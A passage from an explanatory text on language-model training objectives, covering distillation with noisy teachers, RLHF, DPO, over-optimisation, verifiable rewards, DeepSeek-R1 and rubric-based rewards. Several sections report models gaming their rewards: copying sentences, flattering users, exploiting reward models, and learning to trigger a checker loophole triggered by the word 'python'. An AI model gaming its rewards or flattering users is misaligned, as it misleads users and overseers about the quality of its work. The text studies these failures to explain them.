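At 20 percent noise, only about one text in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without a mistake. In the worst case, the fixed examples therefore contain very little information about what the clean expert would do late in a text with no mistakes so far. An on-policy learner can reach that point itself and ask the expert what to do next, and the reply still matches the clean expert four times out of five. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed then grows no faster than the square of the text's length.

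This proof assumes that the learner knows the level and distribution of the noise. They also prove a result for unknown noise, which assumes that the clean expert always responds to a situation in the same way and that no single wrong action receives too much of the noise. They require η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any action. This is the same as ηρ < 1 − η, which ensures that the right action remains the noisy expert's most common one. The learner can therefore remove random mistakes by finding the most common action, as the chess networks did, but it can't remove a mistake that the expert usually makes.

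Under the theory, standard on-policy distillation should also be changed so that the student writes its practice text greedily, as it will in use, instead of sampling. The researchers tested this by training small networks to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. With a clean expert, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. When the expert had a 20 percent chance of an error at each token and produced only random tokens after its first error, students trained with the greedy version reached perfect accuracy. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.

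In a test on school mathematics problems, the teacher solved 60 percent at normal temperature. At a temperature of 4, it solved none and served as the noisy expert. With the teacher at normal temperature, every on-policy method clearly beat behaviour cloning, but the student was much smaller than the teacher, so noise may not be the reason. With the noisy teacher, only the greedy version with reverse KL learned anything. The standard method failed in both noisy tests, so the proof explains the advantage of a modified form of on-policy distillation better than it explains the success of the form that developers mostly use.

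## Objectives that learn a ranking from people

The programs that tagged pretraining text could find insults and phone numbers, but nobody has a program that recognises a good summary. People can, however, say which of two summaries they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these comparisons to train a model to score new summaries, and then train the text model to write summaries that score well.

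### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The text model, normally after supervised fine-tuning, writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. They train the text model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

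In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe trying ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons, which avoid two problems with ratings. Good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed during training.

Step 3 relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

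P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If two answers have equal scores, raters should split evenly. A lead of 1 means that 73 percent prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

The reward model is typically a copy of the text model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its loss on a comparison is

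−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

This is the familiar cross-entropy loss, applied to the raters' choices instead of to words, so the reward model also learns by imitation.

Suppose a text model has learned from the collection in which only 40 of 100 texts name Canberra as Australia's capital. It gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 and Sydney 0.6. If raters choose Canberra in 73 percent of comparisons, the reward model can fit this by scoring Canberra 1 and Sydney 0.

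### The target of the training

Write p₀ for the starting model and p for the model in training. Step 4 maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is the penalty, and β sets its price. The best p is the idealised RLHF distribution that explained the results of Tan and colleagues:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β log [p\*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

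β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. With the rewards above and β = 0.5, Canberra's weight is 0.4 · e² = 2.96 and Sydney's is 0.6 · 1 = 0.6. The probability of Canberra is therefore 2.96/3.56, or 0.83.

| Probability of Canberra | Average reward | KL from the start | Reward minus 0.5 · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (start) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
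| 0.83 (optimum) | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

With β = 2 the probability would rise only to 0.52, and with β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.999. The examples still matter at the optimum, because two answers with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities they had at the start.

Nobody can add up Z over all possible texts, so developers approach the target by trial and error. Early experiments usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers and, in small steps, makes those that scored better than expected more likely. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues computed the best achievable trade-off and found that PPO was still clearly short of it after 2 million sampled answers, though more training mostly closed the gap.

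### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same target without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. They start from the equation for r(y) above. For two answers to the same prompt, the term β log Z is identical, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains only the probabilities of the two models, and the loss for a pair becomes

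−log σ( β log [p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log [p(other)/p₀(other)] )

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the implied preference is an even split. At the target in the Canberra example, the bracket is 0.5 · (log [0.83/0.4] − log [0.17/0.6]), which is 1. The implied preference is then 73 percent, which matches what the raters reported, so training stops changing p.

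The gradient raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, with the most weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

On summaries of Reddit posts, direct preference optimisation (DPO) won 61 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. The models had at most 6 billion weights. PPO may not have been at its best in these tests, because on dialogue the researchers found no setting at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model without preference training. The stronger argument for DPO is its simplicity, since it needs only a fixed set of comparisons and an ordinary training loop.

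### Three early experiments

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. For one task, raters read a passage of fiction with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model's continuations won 88 percent of comparisons with the original model's. They also won 77 percent of comparisons with those of a model trained with rewards from a sentiment classifier built from product reviews, so training on people's choices worked better here than using a ready-made measure.

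Summaries were more troublesome. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. It achieved this mostly by copying. Whole copied sentences made up 71 percent of its output on Reddit and 98 percent on news, and raters liked the news article's first three sentences even better. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found no errors in 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained by imitation. But they had asked raters to penalise inaccuracy and not copying, and a rater in a hurry can check for copying very quickly. They concluded that the raters had not been measuring the quality the researchers wanted.

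Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked much more closely with their raters, training them, answering their questions in a chat room and collecting comparisons in large batches. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight model to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation model ten times as large. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but after correcting for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight model about 65 percent of the time.

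The comparisons took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues were unable to put the same effort into collecting better demonstrations as a control. Their result shows that a learned ranking improved on imitation of Reddit users, but it doesn't show that comparing outputs is a better use of a skilled person's time than writing demonstrations.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model answers at a time, which let the team collect up to 36 comparisons from a single ranking. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on these rankings, then used PPO to train the text model on 31,000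 prompts.

Raters preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT won 85 percent of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71 percent when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples. These comparisons combine the effects of good demonstrations and a learned ranking, but Ouyang and colleagues also tested the stages separately. A better prompt, fine-tuning on demonstrations and training on the ranking each brought a further improvement.

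Two other findings concern the difference between likelihood and quality. The fine-tuned model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet further passes improved its human ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that when two summaries both came from a feedback-trained model, the more likely summary was the one raters preferred no more often than chance, while the reward model's choice matched theirs 62 percent of the time. This result agrees with Anthropic's finding that learned rankings do better on graded tasks.

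### Current practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which developers update the comparisons, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. In some pipelines, feedback from AI judges supplements or replaces human comparisons.

For reasoning tasks, the main source of reward is no longer human rankings. *PaperGym* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct final answer, the dominant post-training method for reasoning. For open-ended tasks, researchers increasingly have another language model score answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

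### Whose ranking it is

The score a reward model gives an answer estimates what a certain group of raters would choose under certain instructions, though a definite number may look like an objective measurement. Ouyang and colleagues say their own model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

Raters often disagree. When Ziegler's team asked for the best of four summaries, two raters chose the same one 46 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed on 73 percent of comparisons between two answers, where chance is 50 percent. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which averages out over many comparisons. But raters also differ in taste, and averaging over those differences produces a score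 that may not match any actual rater's.

Training can also exaggerate a narrow majority. If a model names Canberra 60 percent of the time and 60 percent of the raters wrongly prefer Sydney, the fitted score difference is log 1.5, or 0.41, in Sydney's favour. The optimum lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.6 to 0.4 with β = 0.5, and to 0.025 with β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat half of the time. Preference training achieves this only if the raters know better than the writers did, or look up the answer. If most raters share the misconception, the model may repeat it nearly always.

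A group may not even have a consistent ranking. Suppose three raters judge three essays.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three essays the same score, so it predicts an even split in every pair, when the real split is two to one. Each rater is consistent, so more careful rating would not help. One alternative is to drop scores and look for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. Here that means choosing each essay a third of the time.

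The reward model's scores also reflect raters' habits. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-weight reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human judges. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than the people it had learned from.

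Flattery can enter the same way. If someone shares a weak business plan and prefers the answer that praises it, the comparison counts as evidence that praise is better, and the reward model is given no information about how the business later fared. Raters judging answers to other people's questions have less reason to enjoy the praise, so the risk should be greatest where feedback comes from users.

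People can't judge some outputs well. The crowd workers in Gudibande's study missed confident errors outside their expertise, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to miss them too. Stiennon and colleagues used only Reddit forums that the general public can understand, so a rater could read a post and check the summary against it. Few raters could check a long proof or a large program. For such cases, Stiennon and colleagues suggest training other models to help people evaluate the outputs, which would require some way to tell whether the help is honest.

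### Over-optimisation

Even if the raters were ideal, the reward model would only approximate their preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one reward model, using weaker penalties each time, and asked people to judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

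Measuring this decline precisely would require an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a text model against the smaller models and measured how the gold model's scores for its answers changed.

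They used PPO and also a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 to show the shape of the curve.

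| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

In best-of-n sampling, the first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and past a certain point, choosing among more answers gives worse results. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

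Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 2 points above average would then be, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting more strictly for high scores would still improve quality, at half the rate the scores suggest, so noise of this kind can't produce the decline. A more likely cause is text unlike anything the raters compared. The reward model's scores for such text can be badly wrong, and training favors the answers it overrates.

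How far is it safe to go with a given number of comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in quality cannot exceed

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2uM)})

where K is the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons, s the spread of quality among answers and u the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger K is useless without more comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the divergence worth allowing.

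In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and a 70-billion-weight model replaced the raters. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved, and a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form. The proof also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalise between answers. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

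DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it and two variants on models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates (again judged by GPT-4) rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model was the most vulnerable. The decline is less surprising given that the loss depends only on the difference between two answers, so both can lose probability to texts that nobody has compared.

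### Loss of variety

The factor exp(r/β) turns small differences in score into large differences in frequency. Suppose a model starts out telling ten jokes equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the others. The optimal model tells that joke 45 percent of the time with β = 0.05 and 94 percent of the time with β = 0.02. Raters who see one answer at a time to each prompt would never notice the repetition, since their comparisons don't reward variety across conversations.

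Without any penalty, the model's output can even become incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model this way to maximize an automatic measure of positive sentiment, and two samples for the same unfinished sentence both came out as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty prevents this by keeping the model close to ordinary text, but it doesn't determine what kind of ordinary text the model writes. In another run, a programming error reversed both the reward and the penalty in a way that kept the model fluent but trained it to produce what raters liked least. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

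### Fresh comparisons, written principles and AI judges

One remedy for over-optimisation is to keep collecting human judgements of the model's latest answers, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of text it now has to score. In Ziegler's summary experiments, raters preferred a model trained this way to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output, by 64 to 36 percent on Reddit posts and 65 to 35 percent on news. For the simpler task of writing happy continuations, the extra judgements made no difference.

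In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Some recent work omits it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on how models exploit rubrics, trains without a KL term but deducts up to half a point from answers longer than 4,096 tokens. This deduction targets one known weakness. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO in 2024, over-optimisation continued, so length was evidently not the only feature that training could exploit.

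Other methods change who does the judging. In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. In one prompt from *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the judge reads a conversation and two possible replies, then chooses the one that better satisfies a single named principle, regardless of how good it is otherwise. People can inspect and debate a written principle more easily than the tastes of 40 contractors. Narrow questions may also reduce disagreement, since raters who can't agree on the best summary may still agree that one summary contains an error.

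Someone still has to choose the principles and decide how much each one counts, and the judge has biases. In the 2023 DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than they did. With a simple prompt, it preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47 percent of the time. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure rose to 54 percent, so a small change in wording reversed the result. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time.

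Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), one version of GPT-4.1 scored answers during training and another judged the finished models. On one chat benchmark, the win rate of a 7-billion-weight model rose 69 percent in relative terms, but only 33 percent after a correction for length. For a newer 4-billion-weight model, the correction did not reduce the gain.

*Rubricon* (2026) used automatically written rubrics to train a 9-billion-weight model on 1,204 health questions, and tested it on 500 others with rubrics written by experts. Its rubrics produced better scores than the strongest competing set at every stage of training. Expert rubrics make this a more demanding test than simply asking which answer is better. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applied the rubrics in both training and testing. If it tends to give credit for points that an answer only appears to make, the trained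 model could learn to write such answers, and its higher test scores would look like improvement.

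## Objectives that reward checkable results

"Canberra" is the right answer to a question about Australia's capital, regardless of what most people write or which answer raters prefer, and a program with an answer key can confirm it. A procedure that checks outputs in this way is called a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several fields that have one: algebra software can compare formulas, unit tests can run code, proof checkers can check proofs, databases can confirm facts, and games end in a win or a loss.

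Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of automatic checks. The objective is the same as in RLHF, but a program supplies the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

### One update from eight attempts

Developers often use GRPO for this. Within a group of attempts at the same question, an attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

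Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass.

1. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75), or 0.433.
2. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
3. Each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
4. Training raises the log-probability of every token in the passing attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers it for every token in the failing ones, with a weight of 0.58.

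All tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Training favors useful steps over useless ones only across many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that pass.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
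| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. Developers sometimes give partial credit to get training started. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and earned some reward for programs that compiled but failed verification. The reward rose quickly, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the model got better at writing verified programs.

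Pass or fail is a full ranking criterion because it doesn't depend on how often anyone writes an answer. Frequency still affects which answers can be found in training. In the idealised optimum of the previous section, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, a right answer with a starting probability of one in ten thousand would rise to 69 percent. In practice, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight sampled answers would contain it, so it would rarely be rewarded.

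### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model DeepSeek-V3 without any supervised fine-tuning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model made 16 attempts at each question. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and a second reward of equal weight depended on whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these questions because it had found such models easy to exploit in large-scale training.

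R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps, although the reward did not directly depend on either.

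R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Its training rewarded a clear solution no more than a muddled one with the same final answer. For the finished model, R1, the researchers started again from the base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is a win rate on general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
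|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: checked rewards only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Base model after imitating a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| … then checked rewards, plus one for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| … then imitation of reasoning and general text | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| … then checked rewards and learned preference rewards (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The first round of checked rewards added 15 points in mathematics but only about 6 in general chat. Chat improved most in the last stage, when the researchers introduced reward models trained on preferences. They used these for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

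R1-Zero learned to reason partly from examples in its pretraining text. DeepSeek's researchers note that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

A smaller comparison by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on about 7,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 21 to 56 percent with checked rewards and fell to 18 percent with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. However, the fine-tuned model had to answer without any reasoning, so the difference reflects the effect of reasoning as well as that of the reward.

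Results from Qwen models need extra caution. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty verifiers and describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. R1-Zero is better evidence in this respect because it has a different base model.

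### What a check leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no reward model to exploit, so it can fail only when an output passes the check without being correct. There are many ways for an incorrect output to pass a check.

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. If it simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, it gets the correct answer, 1/4, and the attempt receives its full advantage. The same method turns 15/55 into 1/5, when the answer is 3/11. Over many problems, sound methods pass more often than unsound ones, so training should still favour them on average. But training can leave in place a bad step that rarely changes the final answer, and that step will mislead someone who reads the solution for its argument.

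Tests can miss faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded 80-fold the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which lowered models' pass rates by up to 19 to 29 percent. In another study, an automated attacker searched for wrong repairs to real software that still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled. Similarly, Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof of it is worthless.

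Checkers also reject correct answers, for example when the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers equal in value to the key.

How much do such errors matter? Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that fail. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference that drives learning is

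J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is 1 minus the two error rates, so a checker with 10 percent false passes and 20 percent false failures has a J of 0.7. If the errors are random, a smaller J mostly slows learning. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model still scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30 percent, so not all models tolerate this many errors.

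Checker errors do far more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic checker that passed any response containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half of the time did no such harm, because it earned too little reward compared with ordinary attempts. The group-relative update amplifies whatever passes, so a small loophole can do more harm than a high rate of random mistakes. The result resembles over-optimisation of learned scores, and the reward alone doesn't reveal it. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

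### Reasoning that predicts the next word

Most text has no answer key, so some researchers have tried to use the text itself as one, which would make any document suitable for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a model reason before it predicts the next token of a document. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches what follows and 0 otherwise.

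A program can verify with certainty that a predicted token matches the next token in a document, but the match shows only what somebody wrote. If the document continues "The soup was too" with "salty", the prediction "hot" gets no reward. The expected reward is p, the probability the model assigns to the actual token, so maximising it is the same as minimising the average 1 − p loss. This reward therefore still trains the model to imitate, in a form that favours the most common continuation.

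The reasoning is new, though, because no example shows the model what to think before each word. The experiment started from a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, training only on tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. On the hardest held-out tokens, the starting model was 20.4 percent accurate when predicting directly, and the new model was 23.8 percent accurate. After both models were trained further on checked answers to other problems, the new model solved 58.3 percent of a test set and the starting model solved 52.7 percent. The gains are modest and come from mathematical text and a model that could already reason, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on general text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same approach to longer passages, using the next segment of a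 document as the correct answer.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the exact match with a graded reward. The model writes a short thought, and the reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log-probability of the actual next token:

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p̄ is a slightly older, averaged copy of the same network, which predicts the next word without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of "salty" from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.92. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, averaged over the words people actually write next, the reward equals the cross-entropy without the thought minus the cross-entropy with it. Thoughts are therefore scored by how much they reduce the imitation loss.

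Of the casual posts about Australia, 35 percent name Canberra as the capital. Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 without generating a thought. If it then reasons that the writer is careless and probably believes the capital is Sydney, it might lower the probability to 0.35, for an average reward of +0.13. If it instead recalls the true capital and raises the probability to 0.99, the average reward is −2.22. The same recall would earn a positive reward if the text were an atlas. RLP therefore encourages a model to work out what a writer will say. This often requires knowledge and logic, but RLP encourages correct conclusions only where writers reach them.

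In the experiments, this kind of reasoning carried over to tests with right answers. A 1.7-billion-weight Qwen base model averaged 30.3 percent across mathematics and science benchmarks. Further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised the average to 30.9 percent, while RLP raised it to 36.0 percent. After identical fine-tuning and training on checked answers, the three models averaged 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5 percent, so RLP kept about half of its advantage over ordinary pretraining.

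A model with 12 billion weights improved much more, from 42.8 to 61.3 percent. Part of that jump may come from learning to answer in the expected way, since the base model had scored 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. After the same later training, its lead in mathematics was about 5 points.

### The probability of a reference answer

Training can also do without a verifier by letting the model reason about a question, then basing the reward on the probability it gives to a reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several rewards of this kind. Using the probability itself is, on average, equivalent to sampling an answer and giving a reward of 1 for an exact match. Using its logarithm brings the reward closer to the pretraining loss.

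The choice between probability and log-probability as the reward matters mainly for long answers. Suppose the model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 0.7. The whole proof then has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so a reward equal to that probability is practically zero however the model reasons. But reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.71 improves the log-probability from −71.3 to −68.5, a difference that training can use.

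The table shows a 3-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics problems with short answers.

| Training | Accuracy, always taking the top token | Accuracy when sampling | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability as the reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
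| Log-probability as the reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

All three rewards led to similar accuracy when the model gave its most likely answer. The log-probability reward did worse when the model sampled its answers, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model keeps some probability on other answers. Each reward is only as good as the answer key. If the reference is the correct number and has only one usual form, the model's probability of producing it is also its probability of being right.

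On long proofs, training with the log-probability reward turned into plain imitation. The model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and its perplexity on the reference proofs ended at 3.04, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. At the start of training, the model gave the reference proofs a higher probability after shorter reasoning, so the reward favored shorter reasoning. On short-answer problems, the reasoning recovered its length later in training. Penalizing short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite another group that beat fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

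A method that beat fine-tuning on this measure would only be better at predicting the reference proofs. A valid proof that differs from the reference gets a low score, and so does a good essay with its argument in a different order.

### Rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 separately checkable points for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. A language model then judges each answer, and one version of the reward is

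r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies point j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the point's weight. For a question about a nosebleed, the rubric might include leaning forward (essential, weight 1.0), pinching the nose for ten minutes (important, 0.7) and explaining the cause (optional, 0.3). An answer that covers the first and last points earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. With a single point, such as a correct final answer, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifier.

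Gunjal and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight Qwen models on 3,500 health questions and tested them on 1,000 others, using rubrics that physicians had written.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
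| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up the points by formula. The test also uses rubrics, which somewhat favours rubric training.

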